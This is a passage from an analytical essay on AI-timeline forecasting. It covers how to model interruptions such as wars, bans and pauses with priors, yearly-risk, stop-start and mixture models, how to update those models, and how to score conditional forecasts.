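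They warn that the formula works poorly when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both are true of a worldwide halt to AI development. If serious attempts to bring about a halt began in 2023, the record covers about four years. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 6 chance of a halt next year and an 80% chance within twenty years, while the time-invariant version gives 1 in 5 and 83%. These figures come almost entirely from the formulas' starting assumptions, because four years without a halt provide very little evidence.

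### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's generalisation lets the forecaster replace those assumptions. He built it to estimate when AGI would arrive, but the mathematics applies equally to an interruption that has never happened. It has four inputs:

- **The first-trial probability** is the chance of the event in the first trial, before any record exists.
- **The number of virtual successes**, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate.
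- **The start time** is the date from which quiet years count as evidence.
- **The trial definition** may be a year or some other unit, such as a given increase in spending.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance in the next trial after n trials without an event is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. The table keeps v = 1 and changes the first-year chance:

| Chance in the first year | Next year's chance after 4 quiet years | After 70 quiet years |
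|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 72 |
| 1 in 30 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 104 | 1 in 170 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 304 | 1 in 370 |

When the record is short, the estimate depends almost entirely on the first-year chance the forecaster assumes. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives a 16% chance of a worldwide halt within twenty years, compared with 80% under Laplace's rule. Forecasters therefore have to base the first-year chance on other evidence, such as how often governments have halted other controversial technologies in the first years after people demanded a halt. Davidson took a similar approach for AGI, using past attempts at ambitious technologies, and calls the choice of cases highly subjective.

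The number of virtual successes, v, matters more when the record is long. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 trials without an event lower an initial chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 if v = 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v = 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 for AGI. A forecaster with solid evidence about the risk, perhaps from dozens of similar cases, could reasonably use a higher value.

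The start time should exclude years in which the event was impossible or nobody was trying to bring it about. For example, centuries without an engineered pandemic are not evidence that the risk is low now, because nobody could engineer one until recently.

Davidson compared defining a trial as a calendar year, a percentage increase in research effort, or a percentage increase in computing power. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. The last two were higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, so each year would contain more trials. A similar choice arises for bans. If the chance of a ban depends on how often AI alarms the public, each new generation of AI systems may be a better trial than each year, and the yearly risk of a ban will rise when progress speeds up.

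### Catastrophes that leave no record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical frequencies understate the most destructive risks, because a catastrophe that leaves no observers goes unrecorded. In their simplest example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking in some past period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no catastrophe and five survive one, so only five of the 55 worlds with historians, or 9%, have a catastrophe on record. Historians who took 9% as the probability of a catastrophe would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

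Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of a low risk, and that the two effects cancel. Suppose the record covers 100 periods, with nine catastrophes that people survived. Survivors in a world with a 50% risk per period would typically see such a record, but that world has only about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of lasting 100 periods, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for a world with a 9% risk. Someone with this record should therefore estimate the risk at around 9%, which is what the plain count gives.

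Thomas's argument looks right for long records. A single period, as in the first example, is weak evidence for any rate, whether or not anyone survives to study it. The dispute concerns only the few interruptions that might kill everyone, because wars, bans and chip shortages leave plenty of people to record them.

### Why an average rate is not enough

All these methods leave the forecaster unsure of the true rate. Entering the average into the model as though it were the known rate gives the wrong chance of no arrival.

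In the worked baseline, a known 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment gives a never share of 23.1%. If the forecaster instead gives even odds to a risk of 0% and a risk of 4%, whatever the speed of AI progress, the average risk is still 2%, but the never share falls to 17.2%. This is the average of the never shares for the two risks, which are zero and 34.5%. The 4% risk gives much less than twice the 23.1% share because some of the additional events happen in futures that an earlier event has already derailed.

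The average risk falls during the wait, as the arrival rate does in the worked baseline. After twenty years with neither AI nor derailment, the chance that the risk is 4% has fallen from 50% to 31%, and the average risk has fallen from 2% to 1.2% a year. A model with a fixed 2% risk leaves out this decline. As long as the risk is unrelated to the speed of progress, uncertainty about a constant risk always makes the chance that AI never arrives smaller than the average risk implies.

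Estimates from Laplace's rule are very uncertain. In the time-invariant version, 70 quiet years imply an average rate of 1.4% a year, but the true rate could easily be a tenth of that or twice as much. Using the average rate in the worked baseline gives a never share of 18.4%, while averaging the results over all possible rates gives 15.6%.

This is also a second way a shared cause matters. Suppose war and regulation each have even odds of posing no risk or a 2% yearly risk. If the two are unrelated, the total may be 0%, 2% or 4%, and the never share is 20.2%. If both depend on whether the great powers get along, the total is either 0% or 4%, and the never share is again 17.2%. Neither event triggers the other here, so their rates still add within each future, and the link only makes the total more uncertain.

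### Risk in fast and slow worlds

A link between the risk and the speed of progress, as in the earlier example with risks of 0.5% and 3.5%, has a much larger effect. In every row of this table, today's average risk of permanent derailment is 2% a year:

| Yearly risk of derailment | AI by year 10 | Median | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, known | 56.8% | 6.7 years | 23.1% |
| 0% or 4%, unrelated to speed | 57.0% | 6.7 years | 17.2% |
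| 4% in the slow world, 0% in the fast world | 58.3% | 6.3 years | 28.6% |
| 4% in the fast world, 0% in the slow world | 55.6% | 7.2 years | 5.9% |

The chance that AI never arrives in a given world equals the yearly risk of derailment multiplied by the average number of years until either AI or derailment comes. With a 4% risk, that wait is 14.3 years in the slow world and 2.9 years in the fast one, so the chance of no arrival is 57% in the slow world and 12% in the fast one. The two worlds are equally likely, so each contributes half its figure to the overall chance.

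The forecast with the highest never share also has the earliest median. If only the slow world is at risk of interruption, the fast world keeps all of its early arrivals, and these largely determine the median. A forecaster who reports only the median of such a forecast will seem less worried about interruptions than someone whose never share is a fifth as large.

Interruptions could plausibly be more likely in worlds where AI progress is fast or in worlds where it is slow. Rapid progress may provoke a response that stops it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to raise the risk of war. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses rules that slow a risky technology so that society can still halt it after learning more about the danger. Such rules would mostly affect fast worlds, because they only restrain developers who would otherwise exceed the limit. Slow progress could also make interruptions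 more likely, since investors are more likely to abandon AI if it disappoints them. Fragile chip supplies could make progress both slower and easier to derail. To get a figure for each world, a forecaster can ask a conditional question, such as "If current methods suffice, how likely is a ban next year?"

The same exposure matters when converting a share into a rate. A forecaster may feel more confident about a 10% chance that interruptions prevent AI altogether than about any yearly figure. That 10% corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.65% in the worked baseline, 3.3% in the fast world alone and 0.33% in the slow world alone.

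### How long interruptions last

For temporary interruptions, the modeller also needs a distribution of lengths. Past wars seem a natural source. Freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) gives a median length of 139 days and a mean of 408 days for wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The longest, a phase of the Vietnam War, lasted 3,734 days.

The choice of wars changes the answer. According to Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, wars between states since 1946 lasted 2.1 years on average and civil wars 3.5. Their longest war between states lasted 11 years, while one civil war had lasted at least 63. (The 2.1 years may look longer than the 408 days partly because of rounding. The 3,734-day war ran from 1965 to 1975, which is just over ten years by the calendar, but 11 if one counts every year in which there was fighting.)

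None of these figures measures how long a war would interrupt AI. A war could destroy a chip factory in four days, the length of the shortest war in the dataset, and the owners might need years to rebuild it. A ten-year civil war in a country without an AI industry would cause no delay. A better dataset would record the time from the first disruption of an industry until it regained its previous output. There may be only a handful of such cases, so the modeller has to choose between a few relevant recovery times and a larger set of war lengths.

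The mean is particularly hard to estimate because it depends on rare long interruptions. Leaving the Vietnam War out of the 95 wars would lower their mean from 408 days to 373 but hardly change the median. If one interruption in 200 were a dark age lasting 200 years, these dark ages would add a year to the mean and nearly double it, yet a sample of 95 interruptions would more likely than not contain none. The average stretch in the stop-start model uses the mean, so a modeller who estimates it from a short list of recoveries will probably make the late percentiles too early. It is safer to estimate the ordinary lengths from data and then add a long tail with a stated probability.

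Leaving out interruptions that are still under way introduces a similar error, because long ones are the most likely to be unfinished when someone compiles the list. If an interruption is under way at the time of the forecast, its expected length should also reflect how long it has already lasted. Freerangestats.info did this for the war between the US, Israel and Iran after 74 days. Among past wars that lasted at least that long, the median total length was 261 days, with an 80% range of 95 to 1,752 days. The median remaining time was therefore 187 days, longer than the full length of a typical war.

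Estimates for regulatory pauses need their own set of past cases. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, examine twelve moratoria and divide them by purpose: to assess and manage a risk, to take a position in a conflict of principle, or to help the parties reach a bargain. Their cases include the US pause on funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, which lasted about three years, and the ban on commercial whaling, which has been in force since the 1980s. An average of these two lengths would describe neither case, so a forecaster first has to decide which kind of pause AI would get.

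Some proposed pauses would end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt that governments could lift once they had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, which would probably take years or decades of work. Estimating the length of such a halt means forecasting how quickly safety research would succeed, and records of old moratoria help little with that.

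Such a forecast may include some chance that the condition is never met. Suppose a pause has a 70% chance of lasting three years, a 25% chance of lasting fifteen and a 5% chance of lasting forever. If such pauses begin at a rate of 2% a year, the permanent ones add 0.1% a year to the rate of permanent derailment. The remaining 1.9% a year are temporary interruptions, with a mean length of 6.2 years, about twice the median.

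## Comparing the methods, choosing one and updating it

The choice of method can change a forecast as much as the rates and lengths that go into it. These are the results for the worked baseline, side by side:

| Method | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 30 | Median | 90th percentile | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 45.8% | 60.5% | 79.7% | 6.0 years | 53.6 years | 0% |
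| 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment | 44.0% | 56.8% | 70.2% | 6.7 years | none | 23.1% |
| 30% chance of a five-year delay | 32.1% | 56.1% | 78.7% | 8.1 years | 55.2 years | 0% |
| Stop-start, 6% a year, mean length five years | 42.3% | 55.7% | 75.0% | 7.4 years | 70.4 years | 0% |
| Mixture with a 23.1% never share | 35.2% | 46.5% | 61.2% | 12.9 years | none | 23.1% |

Only some pairs of rows can be compared fairly. The yearly risk and the mixture model have the same never share, so they differ only in which arrivals they remove. The added delay and the stop-start model both use interruptions that last five years on average, but the first delays arrival by an average of 1.5 years and the second by 5.5. These two temporary methods are not matched to the two permanent ones on any measure.

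Three of the four methods give nearly the same probability for year ten, between 55.7% and 56.8%. Their probabilities differ by 12 percentage points at year five and by more than eight at year thirty, so agreement between two forecasters about the next decade is weak evidence that they assume the same interruptions.

### Which arrivals disappear

The yearly risk and the mixture model both remove 23.1% of futures, but they take them from different periods:

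| Arrival in the baseline | Share of futures | Removed by the yearly risk | Removed by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–5 | 45.8% | 1.8 points | 10.6 points |
| Years 5–10 | 14.7% | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Years 10–30 | 19.2% | 5.8 points | 4.4 points |
| After year 30 | 20.3% | 13.6 points | 4.7 points |

At year six, when the baseline reaches 50%, the forecast with the yearly risk is 2.2 points lower and the mixture is 11.6 points lower. The forecast with the yearly risk takes another 0.7 years to reach 50%. The mixture's gap is about five times as large, but it takes ten times as long to close, because most of the fast worlds have already reached the milestone by year six.

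The order reverses for the second half of the century. The mixture gives a 15.6% chance that AI arrives after year thirty, while the yearly risk gives 6.7%.

### Early delays and late delays

An added delay lowers near-term probability the most because it removes 30% of arrivals in each of the first five years, but nearly all of them still happen later. By year fifty the baseline gains only about a third of a percentage point a year, so delaying 30% of futures by five years lowers the probability of arrival by half a point. The stop-start model still lowers it by 4.7 points at year fifty, because long projects are interrupted repeatedly.

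Some of this contrast arises because the average delays differ. An added delay with a 30% chance would have to last 18.3 years to match the stop-start model's average of 5.5 years. The probability of arrival by year thirty would then be 74.8%, close to the stop-start model's 75.0%. But the median would be 18.4 years, compared with 7.4 in the stop-start model, and the 90th percentile would be 60.3 years, compared with 70.4. So even with equal average delays, the added delay mainly postpones early arrivals, while the stop-start model mainly postpones late ones.

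### A race instead of a row of coin flips

Changing a model's structure has similarly changed a conclusion about AI risk. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* examines uncertainty about a risk model's input numbers, and a companion essay keeps those inputs but changes the structure. The companion essay starts from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps that lead to an AI catastrophe. The steps have no dates, so the model can't account for one happening too late to matter.

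The companion essay adds timing to the calculation. In this version, a catastrophe from out-of-control AI happens only if it comes before an unrelated catastrophe and before researchers solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Both versions use inputs from a survey of people concerned with AI risk. The essay fixes the probability of each step at its mean, so only the timing can change the result. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe drops from 9.8% to 6.7%.

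About a fifth of the survey's responses put the solution to alignment before the catastrophe. The race model includes these cases because it draws dates at random from the responses. A model that used only the medians, which put the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and the solution in 2060, would have the solution arrive a few years late in every future. Putting the mean arrival time into exp(−λT) makes the same mistake of replacing a range of possible times with a single value.

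The lower figure is not necessarily closer to the truth. In the race, alignment is a single discovery that removes all the risk, and some of the probability moves to other catastrophes rather than to good outcomes. Changing a model's structure can also raise the estimated risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model with several layers of protection against AI catastrophe and argues that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

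### Would early AI escape?

To choose a method, a forecaster can ask what the obstacle would do to AI that was otherwise going to arrive next year.

An obstacle needs a yearly rate if AI would probably escape it by arriving before it happens. A yearly risk of derailment suits events that would stop AI development permanently, and the stop-start model suits those that would only pause it.

An added delay suits an interruption that would postpone AI by the same amount whenever it would otherwise have arrived, such as a halt that starts today. If the obstacle already makes AI impossible, it belongs in a mixture model. A forecaster with no opinion about the distant future should end the forecast at a horizon and say that it stops there.

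This test doesn't fit events whose risk depends on progress rather than time. In discussing the loss of control over AI, Gan separates "state hazard", which builds up each month that a system of a given capability is in use, from "step hazard", which comes with each advance to a stronger system. Derailment could involve both kinds of hazard. A pandemic can start in any year, but a permanent ban may be most likely just after a new system has alarmed the public.

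Suppose the milestone is ten new systems away, in both fast and slow worlds, and each system has a 2.6% chance of provoking a permanent ban. The chance of developing all ten without a ban is 77%, however quickly they follow one another. The probability of arrival by any date is therefore 77% of the baseline. This is the mixture formula, even though any ban would come in the future.

However, the passage of time affects a step hazard and an existing obstacle differently. After five systems without a ban, the remaining risk from a step hazard is down to 12%, whereas years without AI make an existing obstacle look more likely. A temporary pause adds no step hazard, because nobody is building stronger systems, but if the risk is per calendar year, a pause adds time in which derailment could happen.

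### How a misuse shows in the curve

When a forecaster publishes curves with and without interruptions, a reader can divide one by the other. Each method leaves its own pattern:

| Adjusted probability as a share of the baseline | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of permanent derailment | 99% | 94% | 84% | 77% |
| Added delay | 70% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
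| Stop-start | 97% | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| Mixture | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

A forecaster who worries about future wars should have a ratio close to 100% in the first year. If the ratio stays at 77% throughout, the forecaster has treated future wars as an obstacle that already exists, unless the risk comes with each step of progress. If the ratio starts low and then recovers, the forecaster has applied the full chance of a war delay to AI arriving next year, even though the war hasn't started.

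A fixed delay also puts a kink in the curve. In the example, the yearly chance of arrival jumps from 3.2% to 8.2% at year five, when AI begins to arrive in the delayed futures.

Some mistakes are visible without the baseline:

- A cumulative probability that falls over time probably comes from the fixed-date shortcut.
- A curve that reaches exactly 100% in the last forecast year has probably lost the probability beyond the horizon.
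- If adding a risk makes the median *earlier*, the modeller has probably dropped the runs in which AI never arrives.
- If a forecaster warns of permanent collapse but the curve still climbs towards 100%, the model treats every collapse as temporary.

A curve that levels off below 100% shows that the forecaster allows for the possibility that AI never arrives, but it doesn't show why. In *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, Sanyal (2026) reviews 26 medical models for patients who may be cured or die of something else, and finds that even models with similar names can assume quite different mechanisms.

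According to *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026), a plateau in the combined incidence of all event types may suggest that some patients will never have any of them. For AI, the reader can add the probabilities of derailment and arrival. The sum approaches 100% in a model with a yearly risk of derailment, but levels off at 76.9% in a pure mixture model, which has no derailments to add. Forecasters should therefore publish a curve for derailment as well as one for arrival.

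The plateau may even be a by-product of curve fitting. Sanyal points out that defective distributions can produce a never share without a separate parameter for it. For example, a Gompertz curve levels off at about 77% if its hazard starts at 16.5% a year and declines exponentially at a rate of 11.3% a year. A modeller who chose this curve because it closely fit some published percentiles would have assumed a 23% never share without considering whether AI might be impossible.

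### Combining the methods

Most forecasters will have several kinds of interruption in mind. To combine them, the modeller first applies the yearly risk and the stop-start model to each world separately, because slow worlds are exposed for longer. The modeller then averages the worlds and multiplies by 1 − π to account for obstacles that already exist. If these obstacles affect only slow worlds, the modeller has to multiply before averaging. The last step is to add a delay for anything that follows the technical work, such as regulatory approval.

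Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI is impossible, a 2% risk of permanent derailment per calendar year, and temporary interruptions that start at a rate of 6% a year and last five years on average. In the worked baseline, the probability that AI has arrived is 38.7% by year five, 49.7% by year ten and 62.5% by year thirty. The median arrival time is 10.2 years, and the chance that AI never arrives is 30.5%.

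Together, the three allowances delay the median by more than the sum of their separate effects. Separately, they delay it by 0.8, 0.7 and 1.4 years, and adding those delays together would give a median of about 8.9 years. The combined delay is longer because each allowance moves the median to a flatter part of the curve, where each lost percentage point takes longer to recover.

### After ten years without AI

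If AI has not arrived after ten years, a forecaster should revise the chance that it never will, by an amount that depends on the model. All the figures below start from a 23.1% chance of no arrival.

In the mixture model, AI is impossible in 23.1% of futures, and all of these are still waiting at year ten. AI is possible in the other 76.9%, but only 39.5% of those are still waiting, which makes 30.4% of all futures. By Bayes' rule, the updated never share is

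23.1 / (23.1 + 30.4) = 43.2%.

With a yearly risk of derailment, AI was possible all along, and what matters is the danger still ahead. If the forecaster can see that no derailment has happened, this tells them nothing about the speed of progress, because the chance of ten safe years is the same in fast and slow worlds. The lack of AI does tell them something. It lowers the probability of the fast world from 50% to 6.3%. From here on, derailment has a 6.25% chance of coming before AI in the fast world and a 40% chance in the slow one. The never share is therefore

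0.063 × 6.25% + 0.937 × 40% = 37.9%.

But a derailment could pass unnoticed. Governments might call a ban temporary and never lift it, or an industry might lose essential know-how for good. If the forecaster knows only that AI hasn't arrived, the calculation has to include futures that have already derailed. Of all the futures possible at the start, 23.1% never reach the milestone and 43.2% have not reached it by year ten. (The 43.2% matches the mixture model's updated never share only by coincidence.) The never share at year ten is then 23.1/43.2 = 53.5%. About 25 percentage points of this come from derailments that have already happened and 28 from those still to come.

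| Years without AI | Mixture | Yearly risk, no derailment so far | Yearly risk, derailment could be unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 37.9% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 52.2% | 39.8% | 67.5% |

The middle column never exceeds 40%. Once the forecaster is sure of being in the slow world, the yearly rates are 3% for AI and 2% for derailment, and another year without either doesn't change the chance that derailment comes first. The other two columns approach 100% because a longer wait makes it more likely that AI was impossible or has already been derailed.

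At year ten, the chance of AI arriving is 4.7% a year for a forecaster who knows that nothing has derailed it, and 3.5% a year for one who doesn't know. Medical statisticians call the first kind of rate the "cause-specific" hazard and the second the "subdistribution" hazard. The cause-specific hazard counts only patients who have had no event of any kind, as *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains. The subdistribution hazard also counts patients who have had the competing event. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes these patients as staying in the risk set forever, with an infinite time to the main event.

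Sanyal distinguishes "global" cures, after which none of the events can happen, from "cause-specific" cures, after which a patient can still die of something else. In combined models, the impossibility of AI is like a cause-specific cure, because wars and collapses can still happen if AI can't be built. Peaceful years are therefore no evidence that AI is impossible. With a 5% initial chance of impossibility and a 2% yearly risk of derailment, the chance that AI is impossible rises to 11.7% after ten years with neither AI nor derailment. A global-cure formula would give 14.0%, because it would wrongly count the absence of war as evidence that AI is impossible.

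### What counts as a quiet year

A year in which progress has stopped is not evidence that AI is hard. If a ban took up three of the ten years, only seven years of work have failed to produce AI. The fast world's probability is then 13.1% rather than 6.3%, and the mixture model's never share is 39.2% rather than 43.2%.

The added-delay method updates badly when no interruption has occurred. After five years without AI, Bayes' rule raises the chance that a delay applies from 30% to 44%, even if the forecaster can see that no war has started. In a stop-start model, the forecaster records that no interruption has occurred and updates only on the years of work.

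The chance that AI never arrives can rise without lowering the chance that it arrives next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, with each of the desk's eight drawers equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

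A forecaster who thinks AI is about equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years, or not at all, should expect the same pattern. In the worked baseline, where AI never arrives in a fixed 23.1% of scenarios, both chances fall. After ten years without AI, the probability that it arrives within the next year drops from 11.1% to 2.5%, because most of the scenarios in which it arrives quickly have been ruled out.

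Forecasters usually know more than that AI has not yet arrived. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched their estimate, based on METR's report, that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. The filtered model's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the model predicted slower progress, because the two figures together implied slower growth than most runs that matched only the first.

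The same filter can handle interruptions by removing the runs in which a derailing war has already happened. But it can keep only futures that the model already contains. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. An observation that surprising may mean that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues then looked for reasons why it was wrong.

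### When the condition fails

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be scored if a slowdown happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AI by 2030 if there is no slowdown. Governments then impose one, and 2030 passes without AI. Nobody can find out whether AI would have arrived by then without the slowdown.

The no-slowdown condition in current forecasts could easily fail. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Some forecasters are also campaigning for a slowdown. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions" and calls for a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. If the campaign succeeds, that date can't be tested.

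The solution is to forecast both branches. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that the site scores only the branch whose condition came true. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* describes the same approach for dates, with a separate probability distribution for each branch.

Suppose the forecaster above had also given a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance of AI by 2030 if one occurred. The overall probability of AI by 2030 would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If a slowdown occurs and AI does not arrive by 2030, the 60% forecast still can't be scored, because it assumed no slowdown, but the other two can. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. The 20% forecast scores 0.04 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49.

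Scoring the main forecast only on the period before the slowdown could make forecasters who expected AI soon look worse than they were. Rapid progress may provoke the slowdown, and scoring would then tend to stop just before AI would have arrived. This method would be fair if the slowdown began at a random time.

### Scoring a forecast before the end

Even an unconditional forecast is hard to score while AI hasn't arrived. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 product failures and five forecasters, then scored the forecasts only for the 21% of products that failed within four months. The best-informed forecaster scored worse than one who had the same information but always predicted failure too early. Likewise, judging timeline forecasts only by the milestones that AI has already reached will favour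 forecasters who expect everything too soon.

Their remedy is to fix a horizon in advance and count every unfinished case as "later than the horizon". At each date before then, the scorer takes the Brier score of the cumulative probability, and the total score is the area under these values over time. On this measure, with a ten-year horizon, the worked baseline and the mixture model compare as follows:

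| Outcome | Worked baseline | Mixture with a 23.1% never share |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives after three years | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| No AI within ten years | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The method doesn't require knowing whether AI will arrive after the horizon or never, so it also works for forecasts that include a chance of no arrival. Medians and other percentiles can be scored in a similar way, but means can't, because they depend on what happens after the horizon. AI will arrive at most once, so a single score can't show which model was better.

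The yearly risk is even harder to test. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that people who predict no change look good until a catastrophe happens. Suppose the true risk is 2% a year. In each quiet year, meaning one without an interruption, someone who says 2% gets a slightly worse Brier score than someone who says 0%. A single interruption offsets the penalty from 99 quiet years, but there is a 55% chance that thirty years pass without one. A forecaster can build a record sooner by also predicting smaller and more frequent interruptions, such as factory shutdowns or new export controls.

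### What to record in advance

The condition needs a threshold, a judge and an end date. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" leaves open whether a three-month delay to one company's next model would count. A clearer version might be that no government or agreement halves the growth of the leading company's computing power for six months or more before 2030, as judged by a named organisation. The forecaster should then write down the probability that the condition holds, a distribution of arrival dates if it does, and another if it doesn't.

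A forecast that gives some probability to AI never arriving also needs a rule for when an interruption counts as permanent. Without one, two forecasters who agree on the facts may disagree about that probability because one treats a ban that has lasted twelve years as permanent and the other treats it as a long pause.

Finally, forecasters should predict quantities that anyone can measure along the way. *AI 2027* did this, which let Lifland and Kokotajlo grade its first year long before the scenario's main events were due. They first reported that measurable progress had run at 65% of the scenario's pace, and their preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026 later put it at about 75%. A later slowdown would not invalidate that comparison, because it covers only the period before the slowdown.
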